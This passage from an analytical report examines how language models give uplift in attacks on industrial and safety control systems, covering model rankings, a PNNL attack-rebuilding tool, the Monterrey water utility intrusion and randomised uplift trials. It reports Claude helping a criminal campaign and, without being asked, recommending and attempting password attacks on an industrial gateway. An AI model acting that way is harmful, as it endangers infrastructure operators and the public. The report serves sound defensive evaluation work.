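Booz Allen has given more detail about the method of a separate project, its Cyber Weapon Index. The index covers office networks and no industrial equipment. It is relevant to the early stages of an industrial attack because intruders often enter through the office network, as the Triton attackers did.

The original version, in Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), ranks nine American and nine Chinese models by an index that averages two scores. One score measures whether a model can find flaws in finished software without seeing the source code. The other measures how far it gets through an intrusion, from first entry to administrative control of the whole network. The testers checked progress against network traffic and security logs, so a model could not raise its score by falsely claiming success. The table shows six of the 18 models.

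| Rank | Model | Finding flaws | Intrusion | Furthest stage reached | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | Full control | 80 |
| 2 | Grok-4.5 | 43 | 55 | Full control | 49 |
| 3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 | 53 | Other machines on the network | 46 |
| 4 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 20 | 56 | Full control | 38 |
| 6 | GLM-5.2 | 27 | 47 | Full control | 37 |
| 15 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 27 | First entry | 13 |

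Averaging scores for two different skills produces some odd rankings. GLM-5.2 took full control of the network but ranked sixth, while GPT-5.6 Sol ranked third without doing so. A plant owner worried mainly about intruders crossing the office network would care more about the intrusion score, on which Muse Spark 1.1 ranks second. Only Mythos took control without first being given a stolen password.

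The models typed their own commands and had no scaffold, because Booz Allen wanted to isolate what each could do alone. The testers then gave Claude Sonnet an "attack harness", a scaffold designed for hacking, and found that Sonnet "rivaled" Mythos. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* says this closed a gap of 67 points, but that is the difference between the two models' original scores, and Booz Allen gives no score for Sonnet with the harness. It also calls such software inexpensive without giving a price. Mythos seems to have worked alone in this comparison, and might have regained its lead with the same help.

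Even so, the finding fits the results from CritBench, where better tools raised two models' scores on live equipment by more than 50 points. A ranking of models without scaffolds does not show which would be most dangerous when used by an attacker with a good programmer. Booz Allen acknowledges that it has not tested Chinese or freely downloadable models with optimised scaffolds, which leaves out some of the combinations an attacker could most easily get.

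In the September report, Booz Allen does not state how many times it repeated each test. The Next Web also points out that the report states, in a single paragraph, that all nine leading models scored zero on a real software flaw and that Anthropic's models found it. The scoring rules may explain this, but readers can't confirm that from the report.

The ranking was also soon out of date. Booz Allen's (2026) update of 28 October lists 30 models, with Claude Opus 5 first. Opus 5 took full control of the network in every attempt, with and without a stolen password. China's GLM-5.3-Flash scored 70 on the intrusion half, compared with 47 for the best Chinese model in September. People can run GLM-5.3-Flash on their own computers, where no company can monitor for misuse. Some other models refused to attack unless the tester had special permission from the developer, so their places in the ranking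 partly reflect their safeguards.

### Rebuilding an attack for defenders

Defenders often receive only a written account of a cyberattack. To test whether new protections would have stopped it, someone has to rebuild the attack from that account and run it on an isolated copy of the system. According to PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026), this can take programmers weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars, and organisations that have paid for it have little reason to share the result.

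PNNL's researchers built a tool called ALOHA around Claude to speed this up. A defender describes the attack in plain English, and the tool assembles the steps, runs them and fixes its own errors. The defender then strengthens the system and lets the tool try again. The researchers tested it on a simulated water treatment plant at a facility that PNNL manages for the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The attack had more than 100 steps, and the work took three hours.

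Sources differ on what those three hours covered. PNNL describes them as the time needed to defend against the attack, which suggests that they included changes to the plant's protections. AFCEA, an association for military and government technology professionals, describes them as the time ALOHA took to complete the attack sequences. The result would be more impressive if the three hours included changing the plant's protections.

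The comparison with "weeks" is also loose. PNNL's estimate for human programmers includes reconstructing the attack environment, whereas the facility already had a simulated plant. If the usual job takes two working weeks, or 80 hours, three hours would be about 27 times as fast. If half of those 80 hours normally went into building the environment, the fair comparison would be with the other 40, and three hours would be about 13 times as fast. The saving would still be large, but nobody had a human team rebuild the same attack on the same plant to measure it. PNNL does not give the cost of the model for this test, though it mentions that the tool generated a million tokens in another test.

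Anthropic, which worked with PNNL on the project, describes the simulation as high-fidelity and the work as a proof of concept. "Proof of concept" is a fair label because somebody else had already devised the attack, and the defenders using the tool knew the target and had permission to attack it as often as they liked. The tool turned a description of the attack into a working version. PNNL mentions no separate safety system at the simulated plant.

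The same work would be useful to an attacker, because written accounts of past attacks are often public. Langner expected specialists' methods to spread as ready-made software, but if a model can rebuild an attack from a description, those methods could spread without such software. However, public accounts usually leave out a lot, and PNNL's test does not show how well the tool works when the hard parts are missing.

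### Strengths and weaknesses of demonstrations

A single success can show that something is possible. Forescout showed that a language model can help adapt an attack to a new controller, and no further runs are needed to establish that. Demonstrations often provide this kind of evidence before benchmarks do, because a benchmark takes months to build and check.

Demonstrations can also reveal details that a score would hide. Forescout's account of where Claude got stuck, and of how it wrecked the controller, is more useful to a plant's engineers than a success rate would be. The damage was observable because the equipment was real; a simulated device would have restarted undamaged. Booz Allen also runs laboratories that replicate real industrial equipment and software, according to its *OT Cybersecurity for Business*. Expert testers are good at elicitation, too, because they notice when a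 model lacks a tool or is following a bad idea, whereas an automatic test would only record a failure. The drawback is that nobody can work out afterwards how much of the result came from the expert and how much from the model.

A demonstration is a poor guide to how often a model succeeds, because the testers choose the task, often knowing that a solution exists, and are more likely to publish when the model succeeds. Suppose ten teams each make one attempt at a task that a model completes one time in five. There is an 89% chance that at least one team succeeds. If only successful teams publish, readers will think the model is much more reliable than it is.

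The security company Frenos ran enough tests to avoid the problem of small numbers, but the tests were less realistic because the models only planned attacks and did not carry them out. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes nearly 17,000 tests of ten models, including 2,520 attempts to put together a complete plan for attacking an industrial system. Three of the models succeeded about 90% of the time. If Frenos divided the attempts equally, each model had 252, enough to estimate a 90% success rate to within about four percentage points. Three others, which Frenos considered to be at the frontier, succeeded in only 18% to 32% of attempts, which is surprisingly low. Refusals or the simple scaffold that Frenos used might explain this, but outsiders can't investigate because Frenos has not named the models.

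The companies also have products to sell. Booz Allen's *Press Releases* show that the company announced its index on 2 September together with a new product for countering AI attackers. It also sells security assessments to industrial firms. Forescout ends its report by promoting its framework for automated defence. PNNL has no comparable product, but it wants its tool to succeed, and Anthropic benefits when people see Claude as useful to defenders. These interests affect which tests a company runs and how it describes them, though they don't make the results false. A firm that sells protection gains little by announcing that attackers failed. Forescout's report is the most convincing of the three partly because so much of it is about failure and expense.

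None of the three teams had a control group of people doing the same work without a model. The best substitutes are PNNL's and Forescout's estimates of what experts would have needed. PNNL thinks the model saved weeks, while Forescout thinks it probably wasted time. Both could be right, because the tasks were so different. PNNL's attack was a long series of steps that someone had already worked out, and a model that works quickly and fixes its own errors saves a lot of time on that kind of task. Forescout's task depended on solving one obscure problem inside one device, and the model spent most of its time on wrong approaches. Triton's makers also struggled with the details of a single device. If that is typical of attacks on safety controllers, Forescout's result is the better guide, and PNNL's probably overstates how much a model of that generation would have helped with such an attack.

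## AI use in real intrusions

Forescout, Booz Allen and PNNL had permission to attack the equipment in their tests, and they chose what to publish. Real attackers avoid publishing anything, so outsiders depend on the records they leave behind. An intrusion at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in January 2026 left unusually extensive records.

### The Monterrey water utility

The utility was one victim of a larger campaign. Between December 2025 and February 2026, someone broke into a series of Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of data. In late February, Gambit Security recovered a collection of the attacker's materials and brought in Dragos to study the intrusion at the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes what the company found in more than 350 artifacts, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written.

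The attacker used Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work, including planning the intrusion and writing the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data and write up results in Spanish. OpenAI confirmed the use of GPT-4.1 for analysis and said it had banned the accounts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) counts 1,088 prompts from the attacker and 5,317 commands carried out by the AI across the whole campaign. That is about five commands per prompt, so Claude was doing short stretches of work between instructions.

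The attacker got into the utility's office network and told Claude to survey it. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, software that passes data between plant equipment and office computers. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*, the attacker had not asked it to look for operational technology (OT) systems. Claude classed the gateway as a high-value target, recommended attacking it, and made two rounds of automated attempts to guess its password, all of which failed. The attacker went back to stealing data elsewhere, and Dragos found no evidence that anyone had reached the utility's control systems.

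Accounts differ on how much of this Claude did without being told to. Dragos stresses that the model acted independently, while Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* reports that it attacked the gateway on instruction. Both could be true if Claude proposed the target and the attacker approved it. The attacker would then still have made the decision, but might never have noticed the target without Claude.

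Sources also disagree about the wider campaign. Gambit counts nine government victims, while Dragos counts 11 plus the utility. Check Point describes a single operator, but Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* refers to a small group. Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute have dismissed the reported breach, according to SC Media. The materials Gambit recovered are still strong evidence that the campaign took place, because they came from servers the attacker controlled.

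### Time saved and skill replaced

Two of Dragos' conclusions go beyond the records. The first is that Claude cut tool development from days or weeks to hours. The records can show the hours, but the days or weeks are experienced investigators' estimate of how long the work would have taken without Claude, and they had no human team to time for comparison.

The estimate also assumes that the attacker would otherwise have written the tools by hand. The largest was a 17,000-line program with 49 modules, all based on publicly available techniques. An attacker without Claude might have used existing software for much of the same work, which would make the uplift smaller. The number of commands is also a poor measure of time saved. A person typing one command a minute could enter 5,317 commands in about 89 hours, or just over two working weeks, and the campaign lasted about seven weeks. Deciding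 which commands to type would have taken longer, but nobody knows how much longer for this attacker.

Dragos also concludes that Claude replaced specialist knowledge. Its blog post says the attacker "did not demonstrate meaningful knowledge" of industrial systems. On the page introducing its full report, *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, Dragos goes further: "The adversary had no meaningful OT knowledge. The AI provided it." The first statement describes the evidence, but the second doesn't follow from it, because someone who has come to steal government records has little reason to show knowledge of water pumps.

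Dragos may well be right about the attacker, but the knowledge was modest, since anyone could have learned what the gateway was for by looking up its name. The attacker seems to have lacked a reason to look, which Claude supplied.

That could still matter a lot because, as Dragos points out, far more attackers break into office networks than go after industrial systems. If 1,000 intruders a year got into the office networks of industrial companies, 2% of them tried to go further, and 1% of those who tried gained control of a process, there would be one success every five years. If models prompted 20% of the intruders to try, there would be two successes a year, even though each attempt was no more likely to succeed. A test that measured only the uplift for each attempt would not detect this increase.

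### The August 2026 advisory

On 19 August 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens PLCs. Their warning, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), mixes reports of what attackers have done with judgements about the attackers' purpose and warnings about possible harm.

| Status in the main text | Content |
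|---|---|
| Reported as happening | Attackers search for poorly protected controllers, use AI to write scripts, and read and change data in controllers |
| Judged likely | They are learning about their targets and preparing to disrupt them |
| Described as possible | Stopped production, damaged equipment, interference with emergency shutdown systems |
| Not stated | Who the attackers are, how the agencies know that AI wrote the scripts, any confirmed physical disruption |

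The agencies did not explain how they identified AI use, so outsiders have to take the central claim on trust. The agencies may have had strong evidence, such as conversations with a model, like those Gambit recovered, or information from an AI company. Or they may have judged from the style of the code, which would be weaker evidence. According to The Record's *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, several agencies referred questions to the White House and the NSA, which had not replied when the article was published. The agencies could have good reasons for protecting their sources.

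The agencies also write that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop such scripts, but they give no measurements. The attackers built the scripts on free software for communicating with industrial equipment, which would also have saved time for a programmer working without AI.

The named targets include safety controllers. The list of targeted models covers several Siemens product series and explicitly includes the safety versions of one. But that entry covers every version in the series, so it may describe the range of products at risk rather than a particular incident. The agencies do not report in the main text that an attacker entered a safety controller, changed its program or stopped it from acting.

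The agencies report that attackers changed data in controllers as well as reading it. They suggest that this might have been reconnaissance, testing or preparation, and they treat disruptive changes as a future step. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, also reads the warning as mainly about reconnaissance and testing "rather than confirmed destructive attacks". Siemens, which has an interest in sounding calm, softens the warning further by calling it a "potential active threat", while the agencies, which want plant owners to act, insist that the threat is active and not theoretical.

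Some industrial attacks that summer had physical effects. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) describes attacks that affected water pressure in some American towns and led to precautionary advice to boil water. It also cites a *Telegraph* report that a British power plant shut down for four days after an intrusion. Despite its headline, the article gives no direct evidence that the attackers used AI in either case. It links AI to the water attacks only by noting that the AI-generated script targets a type of device that was also important in those attacks.

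### The closest case to a safety system

Another official warning, published by seven US agencies in April 2026 and updated on 22 July, describes something much closer to the silent failure of a protection (FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure*, 2026). The attackers altered PLC programs and disabled "critical shutdown and alarm logic", so equipment could become unsafe without the operators knowing. At one site, the altered program kept the equipment doing its normal job but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits.

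The agencies don't mention a separate safety system at that site, so the attack resembles the PLCBench tests, in which the protective logic ran on the controller the agent was changing. It is also unclear whether a dangerous condition ever arose at the site, or what other protections would have dealt with it.

The July text does not mention AI, though this doesn't prove that the attackers worked without it. All five agencies behind the August warning also signed the July text, and by August they considered AI important enough to include in their opening summary, so they would probably have mentioned it in July if they had found clear signs of it. Attacks of this general kind don't require today's models. In a campaign that began in November 2023, attackers linked to Iran compromised at least 75 devices and replaced the controllers' programs with malicious ones.

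None of these accounts describes an attacker who used a model to defeat a separate safety system. Such a case could have happened since, because the newest official warning dates from August and intrusions often take months to become public. Dragos published its findings on Monterrey about four months after the break-in. Attackers breached water treatment plants in five Polish towns during 2025, but Poland's security service disclosed this only in May 2026, according to Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026).

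### Does specialist knowledge still protect plants?

Dragos wrote in May that current models "do not provide novel ICS or OT-specific capabilities" (ICS stands for industrial control systems), but that they make industrial systems more visible to attackers who are already inside an office network. The Monterrey records fit the claim about visibility well. Whether they fit the claim about capabilities depends on what "novel" means. Claude did nothing there that was new to the world, but by Dragos' own account it gave the attacker knowledge they lacked, which is enough to count as uplift.

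Monterrey is also weak evidence about what models can't do. Claude never got past the gateway, so the intrusion didn't test whether it could manipulate the controllers behind it. In August, PLCBench showed that GPT 5.5 could work out how to manipulate unfamiliar controllers in a laboratory, and the five agencies described attackers using AI-written scripts on real ones. Dragos's statement about models is therefore out of date, though its description of the attackers of early 2026 may have been accurate.

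Help Net Security argues that whether an attack is a nuisance or a disaster depends on whether the attacker knows how to cause physical harm. It draws on the security firm Kaspersky's review of attacks and contrasts two cases from Israel. At a food producer, an intruder changed a refrigeration system's settings in a way that destroyed its compressors, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. In the other case, malware aimed at water treatment plants deleted itself because of a programming error before it could do anything.

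The contrast supports the argument less well than it first seems to. The intruder at the food producer may have understood refrigeration, or may have changed settings without much understanding and hit on a destructive combination by chance. The makers of the water malware had harmful changes in mind, but they failed because their code had a logic error and they had not finished the part that would have altered the treatment process. Both are programming failures, and programming is what language models do best. If the water case is typical, models could remove an obstacle that has stopped attackers who already know what harm they want to cause.

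Help Net Security argues that the knowledge gap started to close in Monterrey, because a model that recognises an industrial gateway supplies "exactly the ingredient" whose absence has kept such attacks rare. However, recognising a gateway on a network is very different from knowing which combination of settings will wreck a compressor. Claude showed the first kind of knowledge in Monterrey, but the published findings contain no evidence on whether it has the second.

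Brian Proctor, who runs Frenos, told The Record after the August warning that "the barrier that used to be expertise is now time." He called the reported activity the first half of a disruptive operation and said that the second half "is cheap once the first half is done". The warning supports him on the first half, if the agencies' account is accurate. There is much less evidence for his claim about the second half. Triton's makers had reached the refinery's safety controllers and still failed twice, which suggests that the second half is difficult even with that access.

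*The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026 by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, also describes AI-enabled threats to industrial systems as "no longer hypothetical". It draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. The August warning is enough to support the claim if it means only that attackers use AI and target industrial controllers. The group also claims that attackers are moving faster than traditional defences can keep up. Roundtables can show that many specialists believe this, but they can't measure whether it is true, and in Monterrey a reasonably good password was a sufficient defence. WaterISAC, the American water sector's security information service, is more cautious in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*. It expects AI to widen the pool of attackers, but describes AI-enabled attacks as "not yet autonomous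 or highly sophisticated".

Much of this disagreement is about different kinds of knowledge. Monterrey, PLCBench and the August warning together suggest that attackers' ignorance of how to find an industrial system and communicate with its controllers now protects plants much less than it did. They don't show whether models can also help an attacker work out what would make a particular plant dangerous and which protections would still be working. The agents in PLCBench didn't have to work that out, and neither Monterrey nor the August warning includes an example of a model doing so. Attackers may still need that knowledge to cause a disaster at a well-protected plant, but relying on this barrier would be unwise because it is untested.

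### The limits of field evidence

A real intrusion can establish some facts that a laboratory test can't. The Monterrey records prove that an attacker chose to rely on commercial models and got them to cooperate for weeks, and that the models worked against organisations that had not prepared for a test. The records also show that an ordinary defence held, though the attacker had easier things to steal.

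As with Stuxnet and Triton, the cases that become public are not a fair sample. Check Point Research notes that every operation in its review was exposed by the attackers' own security mistakes or by AI companies' monitoring, and none by the victims' defences. Careful attackers are therefore probably under-represented, as are those who run downloadable models on their own computers. Suppose careless and careful attackers are equally common, but one in five of the careless and one in 50 of the careful leave usable records. About 91% of the documented cases would then involve careless attackers, and anyone studying those cases would underestimate what skilled people can do with a model.

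The quality of the evidence varies too. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a Chinese-linked spying campaign that had used Claude. Independent researchers disputed the account, according to Check Point, because the company published no technical traces that others could look for. The Mexican case was more convincing because Gambit had the attacker's files. Often investigators have almost nothing to examine. Intruders who altered the readings of fuel tank gauges at American petrol stations left so little behind that officials may never establish who was responsible, according to Kaspersky ICS CERT. If investigators can't identify the attacker, they are unlikely to find out whether a model wrote the code.

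Counting attacks doesn't solve this problem. Kaspersky ICS CERT reports that more victims are confirming that attackers targeted their control systems to cause physical damage, and language models improved greatly over the same period. But the seven US agencies think Iranian attacks escalated because of hostilities with the United States and Israel, and Kaspersky blames poor security at organisations with little money. Attacks could have risen for those reasons alone.

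Most importantly, measuring uplift requires comparing how an attacker performs with and without a model, and a real intrusion shows only one of the two. The Monterrey attacker had Claude, and nobody can rerun the intrusion without it. Comparing that campaign with attacks carried out without AI would help only a little, because attackers choose their own tools. Those who use a model may be novices who need the help or experts who adopt new methods early, and either would distort the comparison.

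## How to measure uplift against a safety system

In a controlled trial, researchers give a model to some people and withhold it from otherwise similar people, which allows a comparison that a real intrusion can't. Two such trials on breaking into computers and networks appeared in 2026. Their results show what a trial against a safety instrumented system (SIS) would have to get right, although neither trial targeted a safety system.

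### Comparing people with and without a model

In a trial, uplift is the success rate of people with the model minus that of similar people with ordinary tools. If the two groups are not similar, the difference could come from the people rather than the model. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a contest in which about 73% of 120 AI-assisted teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 human-only teams. The 27-point gap does not measure uplift, because nobody assigned the teams at random. The human-only teams may have included a larger share of beginners who entered out of curiosity and solved nothing. Random assignment removes this problem on average, and matching people on experience beforehand helps when the groups are small.

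A study also needs to define "ordinary tools." For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies in fields including biology and cybersecurity. Some studies allowed their control groups only basic internet search, while others provided human experts or other software. Control groups may also get unintended help from AI, which would make the measured uplift too small. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests in chemistry and biology, warns that search engines increasingly include AI and that participants can use a commercial chatbot after hours.

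A company deciding whether to release a new model can miss a gradual increase in risk if it makes the natural comparison, which is with the models people already have. Suppose each of five releases raises an attacker's chance of success by 3 percentage points over the one before. No single release looks alarming, but the total increase is 15 points. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called this a "boiling frog" problem. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) avoids it in one of its thresholds for biological and chemical weapons by suggesting a comparison with a world that has only the best models of 2023. A fixed baseline date would also work for industrial attacks, though it will become harder to find people who still work as they did then.

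### Two trials and a retest

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned the larger trial from the research institute RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people took part (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Half could use models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half had no AI. Participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of linked steps that ends in a complete attack.

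On the easiest chain, access to a model raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical skills. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without a model. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, so Aguirre and colleagues reasonably describe their evidence of greater uplift for novices as limited. If the two skill levels had equal numbers, each comparison was between about 39 people with a model and 39 without. The margin of error could then be about 20 points for each increase and about 28 points for the 13-point difference between them.

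Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with a model, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. These figures are hard to interpret because they cover only people who finished. Random assignment makes the full groups comparable, but the people who finished with a model may differ from those who finished without one. For example, if a model helps weaker participants finish who otherwise wouldn't have, their slow times lower the average speed of the model group.

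In November, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (*Beyond Automation*, 2026) reported a smaller trial with a much clearer result. They matched 40 people into 20 pairs, mainly by experience of penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). One randomly chosen member of each pair could use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, while the other could use no language model. Each person had eight hours and a separate copy of the same network.

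All 40 people got into the outer part of the network. Thirteen of the 20 with a model (65%) then found a weakness in a machine on the internal network, compared with 3 of the 20 without one (15%). The person with the model also earned a higher score in 18 of the 20 pairs. The model did not replace skill entirely, since the highest score without it was 158 and the highest with it was 135.

Yu and colleagues also ran the agent alone once. It scored 76, compared with an average of 27 for people without a model and 66 for people with one, but it never reached an internal machine, which the scores alone don't show. An SIS trial would likewise need to count needless shutdowns, silent failures and accidents separately. A model might make shutdowns more common without making silent failures any more likely, and a combined score would hide this difference.

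The two trials differ in participants, tasks and tools, so nobody can say which difference explains the results. The tools probably explain a good deal, because RAND's participants used models from 2025 as chatbots, while those in the later trial had an agent that could do the work itself.

A retest by RAND supports this. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, using models available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, with simple instructions and a little human help when a process froze, for less than $20 in total. RAND published the original trial in May, when these models were already available, so its finding about the harder challenges was out of date by then.

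The retest measured capability and had no new control group. But if hardly anyone in the trial could finish the harder challenges unaided, and an agent can now finish them for anyone able to install it, the uplift on those challenges must be very large. Sperisen and colleagues noticed that one model had used progress left behind by another, so at least one of the successes was partly due to the earlier model's work. In PLCBench, Zhou and colleagues prevented this by restoring every controller between runs.

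### Who gains the most

Novices lack nearly all the skills they need, and a model could teach them the basics. Experienced IT attackers can cross an office network unnoticed but may know nothing about controllers or industrial processes, so a model could explain unfamiliar equipment to them. Control engineers understand controllers and processes but may never have broken into a computer, so a model could do the intrusion work for them. IT attackers probably have the most to gain against the safety layer itself, because they mainly lack controller expertise and process knowledge.

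Measured uplift also depends on how hard the task is. If novices fail with or without a model, their measured uplift is zero, however much they learned. If experts nearly always succeed either way, their uplift is close to zero. A task of the right difficulty for one group can therefore hide another group's gains, and results averaged over a mixed group are hard to apply to any real attacker.

Evidence from hacking tasks is mixed on who benefits most. *Decompiling the synergy* studied 24 novices and 24 experts doing reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. With a model's help, the novices' rate of comprehension rose by about 98% and matched the experts'. This is relevant to controller expertise, but reliably changing a controller's behaviour takes more than understanding its program. By contrast, *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity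 Competitions* (2026) reports that people with more AI expertise wrote better prompts and got better results, while novices' poor prompts led to errors and failures.

Even a single set of results can support both views. Help Net Security reports that the advantage of AI-assisted teams in the contest was largest among lower-ranked teams. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports that the same contest showed large productivity gains for experienced groups and weaker outcomes for less skilled ones. Researchers can avoid some of this ambiguity by choosing the main measure before they see the results.

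Good advice may also be little help to someone who can't carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. The whole series was completed by 5.2% of those with language models and 6.6% of those with internet access alone, a difference that chance could easily explain. The models had done well on biology benchmarks. Work on industrial equipment might show a similar gap between benchmark scores and practical help, but more of that work is done through a computer, where an agent can act for the user.

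These results provide little evidence about control engineers. RAND compared novices with technically skilled people, and Yu and colleagues matched their participants on penetration testing. A trial aimed at safety systems would need a separate group of control engineers. It would also have to use volunteers instead of real attackers, whose motives and patience may be quite different.

### How many attempts are enough

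Small tests leave a wide range of possible success rates. The table shows 95% confidence intervals for different results, assuming that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 31% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 0 of 100 | 0% | 0% to 4% |
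| 30 of 100 | 30% | 21% to 40% |

In the top row, a model that succeeded 31% of the time would fail ten times in a row with a probability of 0.69¹⁰, or about 2.5%. That is unlikely but possible, so ten failures can't rule out a success rate of almost one in three, which would not be reassuring for an attack that could kill people.

Uplift is less certain still, because it is the difference between two uncertain rates. A standard approximation for its 95% interval is:

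(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates with and without the model, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in each group. Suppose each group has 30 people, and 40% succeed with the model and 20% without it. The uplift is 20 percentage points, with an interval from about −3 to +43, so the model could have doubled the success rate or made no difference. Ignoring the pairing, the same formula gives an interval of roughly 24 to 76 points for access to the internal network in Yu and colleagues' trial. That trial was also small, but the effect was large enough that the interval excludes zero.

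To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 20% to 40%, researchers would need about 80 people in each group. To detect a rise from 2% to 6%, they would need about 375 in each. Success against a well-designed safety layer should be rare, so a trial of the complete attack could easily require more qualified people than anyone could recruit. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants.

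*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) tried out a protocol on volunteers and concluded that seeking statistical power makes no sense for uplift studies, and that a rich description of how people's behaviour changes is more useful. For safety systems, a record of which obstacles the model removed could be more useful than an imprecise percentage. But a regulator can't learn from a description whether a rare success has become three times as common. A small trial can still be worth running if its report states how large an effect the trial could have missed, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends.

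### Why early success sets only an upper limit

No large trial on a safety system is available, but results from the earlier stages of an attack can give an upper limit on its chance of complete success, provided the attack has to pass through those stages. If 30% of attempts gain control of the ordinary process, at most 30% can do that and also disable the safety function. The true figure could be anywhere from 30% down to nearly zero, because attackers who get that far may still fail.

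The limit is an estimate. A model completed Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 65%. The limit also applies only to the same attacker, budget and set-up. An attacker with more time or a different route to the safety system, such as a contractor's existing access, could exceed it.

The human partner also matters. In Yu and colleagues' trial, 13 of the 20 people using the agent reached the internal network, but the agent working alone did not. The comparison is weak because Yu and colleagues ran the agent alone only once, and an agent that succeeded 65% of the time would fail a single run 35% of the time. But it is enough to show why a limit measured for a model alone should not be applied to a person using that model.

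A model can raise success on the complete attack even if it gives no uplift on the early stages. Suppose half of attackers get through the early stages with or without a model. If 2% of them then defeat the safety layer without a model and 20% with one, complete success rises from 1% to 10%. Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern. Everyone reached the outer network, so the model gave no uplift at that stage, but it raised the rate of reaching the internal network by 50 points. RAND's novices, by contrast, gained the most on the first questions of each chain.

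Comparing only the people who reach a late stage can mislead, because those who get there without a model may be more skilled. In PLCBench, only three people got into the internal network without a model, and they were probably among the best in their group, while the 13 who got in with one were probably more mixed. Once inside, people without a model found weaknesses in an average of 8.0 machines and people with one in 7.8, but given the difference in who got in, this doesn't show that the model was no help after entry. Starting randomly assigned people at the late stage would avoid the problem.

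### What a token cap and missing baselines do to a result

AISI combines a model's results on many hacking tasks into one figure, which it calls a time horizon. AISI measures each task's length by the time an expert would need. It then uses the model's success rates on all the tasks to estimate the length of task the model would complete 80% of the time. This estimate was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

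That figure assumes a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, one-fortieth of what AISI allowed on its ranges. AISI kept the cap low to compare models over time, and acknowledges that the cap and its simple scaffold understate what the models can do. Of the six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, GPT-5.5 solved five in every attempt under the cap, and solved the sixth in every attempt only after AISI removed the cap. Without a cap, the leading models did so well that AISI could not calculate their horizons. Capped results are therefore useful for following a trend, but are a poor guide to what a determined attacker could achieve.

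AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest, and it has only a few timings for the six longest. If a task estimated at ten hours takes experts only five, a horizon that depends on that task will be too long. If every task length were wrong by the same factor, the trend would not change. But if only the longest estimates are too high, models will seem to improve faster than they do, because the newest models' horizons depend most on those tasks.

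This matters because the estimated trend has steepened. In November 2025, AISI calculated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold a year, and the next two models exceeded even that trend. Results from METR, a research organisation that measures the same thing for software tasks, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months, so the rapid growth is unlikely to be just a product of AISI's estimates, though the exact rate is much less certain.

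Measuring a time horizon for work on safety controllers would require timing experts on the tasks, and there may be few who are both qualified and willing. It would also leave out much of what matters, including whether the attacker causes a trip that shuts the plant down. An attacker who takes three days without causing a trip is more dangerous than one who causes a trip within an hour.

Elicitation depends on more than the token budget. The software around a model can matter as much as the model, as Booz Allen found when a scaffold changed its ranking of models. In a human trial, the user's skill matters too. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested measuring participants' experience with AI, training them, or balancing the groups by experience. Testing untrained people shows what attackers might gain now, while testing well-trained people gives a better idea of what attackers might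 gain after a year of practice. Researchers can design a trial to answer either question, but they have to state in the report which one it answers.

The model also has to stay the same throughout a trial. One interviewee noticed that a commercial model had begun refusing more requests partway through the planning of a study, although its name had not changed. Companies could prevent this by keeping a fixed version available until the trial ends.

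### Safeguards and defenders

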